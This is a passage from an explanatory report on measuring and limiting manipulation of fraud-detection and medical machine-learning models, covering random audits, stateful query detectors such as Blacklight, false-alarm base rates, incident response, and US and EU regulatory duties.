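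The refund retailer knows even less, because nobody disputes a false claim that it has paid. When it refuses a claim, an honest customer or a fraudster may complain or shop elsewhere, so the reaction doesn't reliably show whether the claim was false.

Investigating only suspicious cases can reinforce mistaken beliefs about which cases are suspicious. If an insurer believes that most false claims arrive at night and investigates only those, it will find fraud only among them, which will seem to confirm its belief. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who use this common strategy can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten car accident claims, and one has a 40% predicted chance of fraud while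 the others have 5% each. Under the common strategy, the insurer would always choose the claim at 40%. Under the random strategy, it would choose that claim 47% of the time (40 ÷ 85) and each of the others about 6% of the time.

Watching a system's scores more closely can't replace missing outcomes. Deng (2026) proves this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* by imagining two worlds with identical scores, audits and settled outcomes. The cases the software approves today are all honest in one world and all fraudulent in the other. Because the true outcomes of these cases haven't arrived yet, no calculation on the available data can distinguish the two worlds. An operator therefore has to assume some limit on how quickly the risk can grow, and needs recent audits for that assumption to be useful.

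### Gold-label audits

In a gold-label audit, an auditor carefully checks a random sample of decisions to establish the true answers. Raff and colleagues recommend these audits to every operator, even those that don't fear an attack, because the results put a probable upper limit on *p*. The auditor needs better evidence than the original decision used. At the refund retailer, for example, the auditor could ask for the item back and compare it with the photograph.

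Suppose the retailer audits 3,000 random claims and finds no manipulation. The 95% upper limit on *p* is

1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

Up to about 1,000 of the year's 1 million claims could therefore still be manipulated. The retailer assumed 14,300 attempts a year when it ranked the threats. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 claims would contain about 43 attempts on average, so a clean audit would still show that the estimate was far too high. If the auditors instead found six manipulated claims, the best estimate would be 2,000 a year, with a 95% interval from about 700 to 4,400.

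The 0.1% limit holds only if auditors recognise every manipulated claim. If they recognised only half, the limit would be 0.2%. Missing replies are more serious. If 200 of the 3,000 customers never sent the item back, the retailer couldn't leave them out of the calculation, because people who made false claims have the most reason not to reply.

At $15 a claim for postage and staff time, the audit would cost $45,000, slightly more than the $40,000 the retailer would lose on 1,000 average claims. But without the audit the retailer wouldn't know whether it was losing $40,000 a year or ten times as much. The audited claims would also give it reliable training labels.

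Audits detect new attacks slowly. If the retailer spreads the 3,000 audits over a year, it checks 250 claims a month, and a month in which it finds no manipulation rules out only rates above about 1.2%. Older results are weaker evidence of the current rate, so Deng adds an allowance for their age. If the audited claims are 60 days old on average and the retailer assumes that *p* grows by at most 0.002 percentage points a day, the ceiling rises from 0.1% to 0.22%.

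Deng's method lets software decide a class of cases only when audits support doing so, and staff decide the rest. In simulated audits on three financial datasets, software decided 67% to 84% of cases, while staff examined 24% to 46%. The shares overlap because staff also audited some automated decisions. These results assume that the risk didn't change between the audits and the decisions. Automation was delayed when staff audited too few cases, and excessive auditing used up the time it was supposed to save.

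### Releasing a few flagged cases

An operator can release a small random share of the cases it would normally block and wait for the outcomes, because an audit can't always establish what would have happened in a blocked case.

Suppose a shop blocks 10,000 orders a year, each for $100, and releases 1% of them. If 70 of the 100 released orders prove fraudulent, the shop loses up to $7,000 in goods. It also learns that about 30% of the orders it blocks, or between 2,200 and 4,000 a year, come from honest customers. That may be worth knowing, and the shop can limit the loss by releasing only small orders. It should also promptly repay anyone whose stolen card was charged, because they did not agree to the experiment.

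A hospital can't treat patients this way. If its software flags a glucose reading as suspicious, releasing the reading could lead to an insulin dose that injures or kills the patient. The hospital should instead check each flagged reading by measuring the patient's blood sugar again with a separate meter. A doctor can compare a suspicious scan with the original on the scanner, or repeat the scan if necessary. These checks show whether the flags were correct without basing anyone's treatment on data the hospital already doubts.

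### Detecting repeated queries

An attacker who adjusts an image after each answer may need thousands of attempts, most of them nearly identical. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for such sequences rather than judging each image alone. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, developed a faster version that works in four steps:

1. The software rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear.
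2. It divides the image into short, overlapping strips and turns each strip into a hash, a code that is practically impossible to convert back.
3. It keeps a selection of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier images and flags the new image if enough hashes match.

Blacklight compares images from all users, so an attacker gains little by changing accounts. Li and colleagues tested it against five kinds of attack that normally needed thousands of queries. It usually recognised an attack within two to six queries, although one kind took just under 40 on average. When the system rejected every flagged image, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying.

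Later tests were less favourable. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved under simplified assumptions that reducing false alarms also lowers the best detection rate such a system can achieve. They found the same trade-off when they tested Blacklight on large image collections, and it was worse when the attacker's images differed more from one another.

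Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added still pictures from fixed cameras, which look alike even when there is no attack. The table gives averages over five kinds of attack.

| Detector | Attack images caught, small photographs | False-positive rate | Attack images caught, larger photographs | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
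| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 0.31 | 91% | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, adjusted settings | 67% | 0 | 54% | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.06 |

Lee and colleagues define the false-positive rate in one place as the share of harmless images that the detector flagged, and in another as the share of flagged images that were harmless. An operator therefore can't use these figures directly to predict how many false alarms it will get. Lee and colleagues' own method also checks whether the model's scores follow a trend over a sequence of queries, as they tend to when an attacker learns from each answer. This method performed best in their comparison, but they ran the comparison themselves rather than having it tested independently.

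Attackers who know about such detectors can adapt to them. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight with a modified attack. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), methods that compare only pairs of images are weak against adaptive attackers.

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight for images and left other data to later work. The refund retailer could use something similar to find reused photographs, but it would have to store fingerprints for much longer than the day or two that Li and colleagues suggest, because the organised group spreads its claims over a year. Claim forms are harder to compare, since two honest customers may both write that a $12 mug arrived broken. Like a query limit, the method misses attacks that somebody prepares on a private copy of the model.

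### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's 1 million claims are manipulated, the most that the clean audit allows. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest claims gives

true alarms = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or 8.3%, are real. Software that refused every flagged claim would turn away 11 honest customers for each manipulated claim it stopped. A person should therefore check each flagged claim against evidence that the detector didn't use.

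Those checks save money only if they cost less than about $3.31 per alarm, because stopping all 900 claims, at $40 each, would save $36,000. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a full-time job, and would probably cost far more than they saved. The savings would compare better with the cost if the retailer could make the alarms more selective.

| Version of the detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
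|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| First version plus a second automatic check | 720 | 500 | 59% |

The last row assumes that the second check confirms 80% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, independently of the first check. After an alarm about photographs, a search for linked bank accounts might be nearly independent of the first check, but a second program that examined the same photographs probably wouldn't be.

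### What to do after an alarm

Many organisations have no plan for responding when a check confirms an alarm. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on workshops and published research, found no trusted standards for monitoring methods. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. The workshops focused on generative AI, but operators of fraud models can easily be just as unprepared.

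Suppose a member of the refund team notices that 40 claims from different accounts show the same crack in different cups. The retailer could respond in six steps:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The team saves the original photographs and forms, the features computed from them, the scores, the threshold, the model version and any overrides. It does this before the next retraining replaces the model. Only a few people should have access, because the files contain customers' personal data.
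2. **Limit automated action.** Almeida recommends building switches into the software in advance, so that staff can change its behaviour without releasing a new version. They can make the threshold stricter, give the suspect feature a neutral value, use a simpler model without that feature, or turn off automatic decisions altogether. Here the retailer could send claims for damaged cups to staff and keep paying the others automatically.
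3. **Find the affected cases.** The team searches earlier claims for the same crack, and then for the devices and bank accounts behind them. It should begin well before the first alarm, since the group may have succeeded for months. It should also look for honest customers whose claims the model held because they resembled the false ones.
4. **Check the retraining data.** Each successful fake has probably entered the training data with the label "honest". The team corrects or removes those records, and returns to an earlier model if the current one learned from them.
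5. **Correct the decisions.** The retailer tries to recover the money from false claims and pays honest customers it refused. A hospital would have to contact patients and their doctors first, before it knew how the attack worked. The operator may also have a legal duty to report the incident.
6. **Retest.** The team runs the preserved claims through the repaired system, then tries new photographs and wording, because a repair may stop only the exact pictures it has seen. It also checks a sample of honest claims before it restores automatic payment.

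Frequent retraining is the usual advice, and Almeida considers it the only sustainable defence at scale because each new model can learn from past attacks. It works only if the operator has first labelled those attacks correctly in the training data, and it can backfire otherwise.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that attackers can add false records while the data is genuinely changing, so that the model adapts in the wrong direction. If the retailer had just begun to sell a fragile new range of cups, it would expect more reports of breakage and would want its model to learn from them. Before training the model on the new claims, it should audit a random sample of them, including some that look normal.

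## What regulators and standards bodies ask for

An operator may have to prove to a regulator, customer or insurer that it has tested and monitored its system. The proof required depends on the country and on what the model does. Laws are binding on those they name, while guidance recommends a way to comply with a law and organisations can usually choose another. Drafts are not binding and may still change. The strictest binding rules apply to medical devices, while most retail models are not subject to any security rules written for AI.

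### Section 524B and the makers of medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has made security a condition of most applications to sell a "cyber device". A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker could exploit. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the ability to connect broadly, to include even a USB port that technicians use only for servicing.

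Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of AI-enabled devices with marketing authorisation at about 1,450, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology. Many such devices meet the definition of a cyber device. The manufacturer of a cyber device must provide:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way to coordinate their public disclosure
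- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, with regular updates and faster ones for critical flaws
- a list of the software components in the device, known as a software bill of materials

These duties are binding, and breaking the second is a prohibited act under the statute. They fall on the manufacturer that applies to FDA, so a hospital's assessor would ask the manufacturer for the documents. "Related systems" include connections to hospital networks, which matters for the unencrypted CT scans that Mirsky and colleagues intercepted. Section 524B applies only to applications made since it took effect, so a manufacturer with an earlier authorisation doesn't have to meet it until a change to the device requires a new application.

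The February 2026 guidance recommends evidence that would satisfy the law. FDA asks for a threat model, proof that each safeguard works against the threats in that model, scans for known vulnerabilities, analysis of the code, and tests with malformed inputs. Penetration testers, who try to break in as an attacker would, should report the scope, length, methods and results of their work, and their independence from the developers. FDA suggests repeating security tests at intervals that suit the risk, such as every year. The amount of evidence also depends on the risk, so a thermometer that controls another device needs more evidence than one that only displays a temperature.

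The FDA says its security objectives apply to devices that contain AI, but none of the tests it lists is specific to machine learning. A CT scan with an added tumour is a well-formed file, so tests with malformed inputs wouldn't show that it misleads the model. The manufacturer would test for this attack only if its threat model included altered scans. A hospital's assessor should therefore read the threat model before the test results.

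The guidance replaced a version from June 2025. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, explains that FDA replaced references to its old quality rules with references to its new rules, which incorporate the international standard ISO 13485. An assessor who finds the June 2025 version in a supplier's file should ask for updated references, but has no reason to assume the tests are out of date.

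### When the manufacturer retrains the model

FDA recommends less evidence for changes that are unlikely to affect security. Its examples include a change to an algorithm that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. For such a change, the manufacturer can submit a short statement about critical vulnerabilities and any repairs since the last authorisation, instead of the full documentation of its security processes. The example doesn't mention retraining, but a retrained model with the same architecture appears to fit it.

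Retraining can introduce poisoned records or remove the benefit of adversarial training without altering the network's connections, so unchanged connections would be a weak basis for judging a model's resistance to manipulation. An assessor should ask for a new attack test after retraining, even if FDA doesn't require one.

A manufacturer can get approval for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers. The FDA published final, non-binding guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025. A manufacturer that expects to retrain a scan reader every six months could include a limit on the attack success rate in its plan and keep using the old model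 if the new one exceeds that limit.

### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled software

A separate draft, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), deals with attacks on models more directly. It names seven threats:

| Threat in the draft | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds false or altered records to the data |
| Model inversion or stealing | Infers details of the model or copies it |
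| Model evasion | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it |
| Data leakage | Gains access to sensitive training or patient data |
| Overfitting | Makes the model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered patient data |
| Model bias | Introduces or exploits errors that affect some groups more than others |
| Performance drift | Changes the data the model receives so that its performance declines |

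Overfitting, bias and drift are more often accidental, but FDA's draft covers cases in which somebody causes them deliberately. FDA would ask manufacturers to explain how their security tests address the model's risks, and it encourages them to plan for monitoring performance after sale.

FDA had not finalised this draft by mid-July 2026, when its page was still marked "Not for implementation". FDA had put the final version on the lower-priority half of its guidance list for fiscal year 2026. In April, MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who runs FDA's device centre, still planned to issue it. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027. This suggests that the draft was still not final, though the priority could concern other AI guidance. An assessor can use the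 seven threats as a checklist but shouldn't describe them as requirements.

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which writes standards for medical equipment, published AAMI CR515:2025 on the security of machine learning in medical devices. It is a consensus report (CR), which goes through less formal review than the association's standards. Following the report is voluntary, and a manufacturer that follows it still has to show FDA that it meets section 524B.

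None of this covers the most common recorded manipulation in health care, the submission of false billing codes. FDA has authority only over software that legally counts as a device, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility. A program that suggests billing codes therefore normally falls outside FDA's rules, and so does an insurer's model for paying claims, because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. FDA may require a manufacturer to prove that its scan reader is secure, but it normally doesn't review the claims model that receives a provider's false codes.

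### NIST's overlay for predictive AI

In January 2026, NIST published an outline of its proposed overlay for predictive AI, which isn't limited to medicine. An overlay adapts security controls from a large catalogue, SP 800-53, to one kind of technology. The outline covers the predictive-maintenance and résumé-screening cases described earlier. Both cases include models that an organisation runs itself and models that a cloud company hosts.

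The outline covers 11 controls. NIST assumes that the organisation already uses its standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. That set contains five of the 11, and the overlay would add the other six. The table shows seven of the 11, with suggested evidence for each in the last column.

| Control | What NIST expects for a predictive model | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Separate identities for training software, the live model and monitoring tools | A list of accounts and the data each can reach |
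| Impact analysis | A check of how even minor changes affect the model's behaviour | Results before and after a change of threshold |
| Vulnerability scanning | Scans at deployment, after significant changes and at intervals based on risk | Dated results for each model version |
| Threat modelling | An up-to-date record of weaknesses in the model, its data and its tools | The threat map and its revisions |
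| Quality metrics | No deployment of a model that misses the organisation's own benchmarks | Attack success rates, and the limit set before the test |
| Preventing data theft | Tests of whether an attacker can extract information about the model or its training data | Results of extraction and privacy tests |
| Real-time monitoring | Automatic detection of poisoning and evasion, with alerts to staff | Alarm settings, logs and the outcome of each alert |

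The quality-metrics control is probably the most useful, because it makes a test result a condition of deployment. But the organisation sets its own limit, so a retailer that tolerated a 60% attack success rate could follow the outline as closely as one that tolerated 1%. For the monitoring control, NIST likewise doesn't specify how many attacks the tools should detect or how many false alarms are acceptable, and the usual drift alarms can easily miss small attacks.

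NIST says the outline is incomplete and names 48 more controls it might include, such as penetration testing, input validation, records of where data came from, and differential privacy. It doesn't explain how to apply these to predictive AI. One would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. That could work well for sensors in a company's own machines, but an employer that screens résumés has to accept them from strangers. None of the 11 controls explained in the outline includes a gold-label audit, so an organisation could apply them all and still not know how many of its decisions were wrong.

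The overlay is running late. NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, but in October the newest document on its project page was still the January outline. It hopes to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents NIST had already published keep their old names, so a search for only one name may miss some.

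NIST states that organisations don't have to use the overlays. A contract could make one binding between a customer and a supplier, but the parties would have to specify the version, because the text may change considerably. The related *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST released it as a preliminary draft in December 2025.

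### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written protection against these attacks into law. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

- manipulation of the training data
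- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- exploitation of flaws in the model

The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The refund retailer that labelled every unchallenged claim "honest" had a similar feedback loop, although its model isn't high-risk.

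The law sets no maximum attack success rate. A provider has to decide what is "appropriate" for the risks and be able to defend that decision. Other articles require the provider to test the system against metrics it has defined beforehand, monitor performance after sale and report serious incidents. A company that develops a high-risk system for its own use also counts as a provider. A provider that fails to meet its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two limits applies.

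Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, which may not cover the best-documented manipulations. A loan applicant who lies about their income, for example, is authorised to submit an application, so a provider could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The same definition of an attacker limited Mauri and Damiani's method. However, the next part of Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err, whoever sends them. Courts haven't settled the question because the duties don't yet apply. Testing for manipulation by dishonest applicants would be prudent, since they are the people most likely to attempt it.

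Article 15 applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties.

| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
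| Emergency triage of patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical AI that needs an outside body's assessment under EU device law | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, expressly excluded from the entry on credit | – |
| Confirming that a person is who they claim to be | No, expressly excluded from the entry on biometrics | – |
| Estimating car repairs from a customer's photographs | Not listed | – |

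The Act excludes fraud detection and identity checks from its high-risk category, even though both attract determined attackers, as the Shanghai tax fraud showed. It classifies systems mainly by the harm they may do to people's health, safety or rights, so a system can be an attractive target and still not count as high-risk.

A provider of a listed system can avoid the classification if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as most credit models do. Systems already in use before the date that applies to them are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The rules for medical devices could change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the devices to a group of products that most of the Act's requirements would not cover directly. Manufacturers should check the proposal's status before planning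 for 2028.

### Technical standards

A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282. Delays to such standards were one reason the EU postponed the duties. Until the EU lists a finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider has to make its own case that its protection is appropriate.

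Another European standards body, ETSI, already has a standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI from design to disposal, including threat modelling, security testing before release, and monitoring of the system's behaviour. The standard is voluntary, and following it gives no presumption of compliance with Article 15. ETSI wrote it mainly for deep neural networks, so a fraud department that uses decision trees would have to adapt it. ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on security threats to AI systems, was in draft in 2025.

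| Document | Scope | Force | Testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Medical devices that can connect to the internet | Binding on manufacturers in the US | Reasonable assurance of security, with no named attack tests | Plan for vulnerabilities found after sale |
| FDA guidance, February 2026 | Medical devices with cybersecurity risks | Recommended | Conventional security tests and penetration testing | Periodic tests, for example every year |
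| FDA draft, January 2025 | Medical devices that use AI | Draft | Tests suited to the risks of the model | Performance monitoring encouraged |
| NIST outline, January 2026 | Predictive AI in any sector | Draft, and voluntary even when final | The organisation's own benchmarks | Automatic detection of poisoning and evasion |
| AI Act, Article 15 and related articles | High-risk systems in the EU | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Metrics defined before the test | Plan for monitoring after sale, and incident reports |
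| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI systems, chiefly deep neural networks | Voluntary | Security tests before release | Logs and analysis of behaviour |

### One file of evidence

A company that sells a scan reader in the US and the EU could keep one file for all of these documents. The file should contain the threat model, including altered scans, and a record of where the training data and labels came from. Each test report should name the testers and state the model version, what the attacker knew, the number of attempts, the success rate and the limit agreed beforehand. The company also needs a list of its software components, a monitoring plan, and a log of alarms, repairs and retraining.

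The assessor should mark each item as required by law, recommended or voluntary. Otherwise a manager trying to save money may drop the list of software components, which section 524B requires, and keep a report written to meet a draft document. A hospital that buys the scan reader won't have most of this material. It can ask the supplier for a summary, but it should keep its own records of who can alter scans on its network and how it checks flagged results.

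### Retail models without an AI-specific duty

The retail uses examined earlier, in their usual form, are not high-risk under the AI Act. In the United States, section 524B does not apply to them, and no federal law imposes an equivalent of Article 15 on shops.

| Retail model | AI-specific security duty | Other law that may apply in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Review ranking, recommendations and product search | None | Digital Services Act, for the largest marketplaces |
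| Payment-fraud scoring | None | Rules on payment security and personal data |
| Automated refunds | None | Consumer rights to a refund, and data protection |
| Pricing and demand forecasting | None | Consumer and competition law |
| Self-checkout cameras that recognise products | None | Data protection, if the cameras record people |

A small change in use can change whether a system is high-risk. A model that judges whether a shop's customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments is high-risk. So is a camera system that identifies passing shoppers by their faces, where the law allows it. A retailer that develops its own model for screening job applicants will also have to meet Article 15 for that model, even though it does not have to for its refund model. If it buys the screening model, Article 15 applies to the supplier, and the retailer has separate duties as a user, such as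 following the supplier's instructions and monitoring the system.

Other laws cover part of the problem. The General Data Protection Regulation requires appropriate security for personal data and regular testing of that security, which is relevant to membership inference but has little bearing on a faked crack in a cup. The Digital Services Act is more relevant, because it requires marketplaces with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess certain serious risks to society and consider how deliberate manipulation of their service, including fake use, contributes to them. Such manipulation could include organised fake reviews. A shop with 100,000 customers has no such duty, and the Act doesn't require even the largest marketplace to measure how often an attack on its ranking model succeeds.

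A retailer loses its own money when it pays a false claim, so it has good reason to protect its refund model even if regulators leave it alone. That reason is weaker when a manipulated model refuses honest customers, because they bear the loss. Consumer law may entitle them to the refund, but it doesn't oblige the retailer to find out why the model rejected their claims.

A retailer that buys its refund model can use its contract with the supplier to fill some of these gaps. The contract could require a test by someone independent of the supplier, an attack success rate below an agreed limit, and notice before each retraining. It could also give the retailer permission to run its own attacks on the live service.
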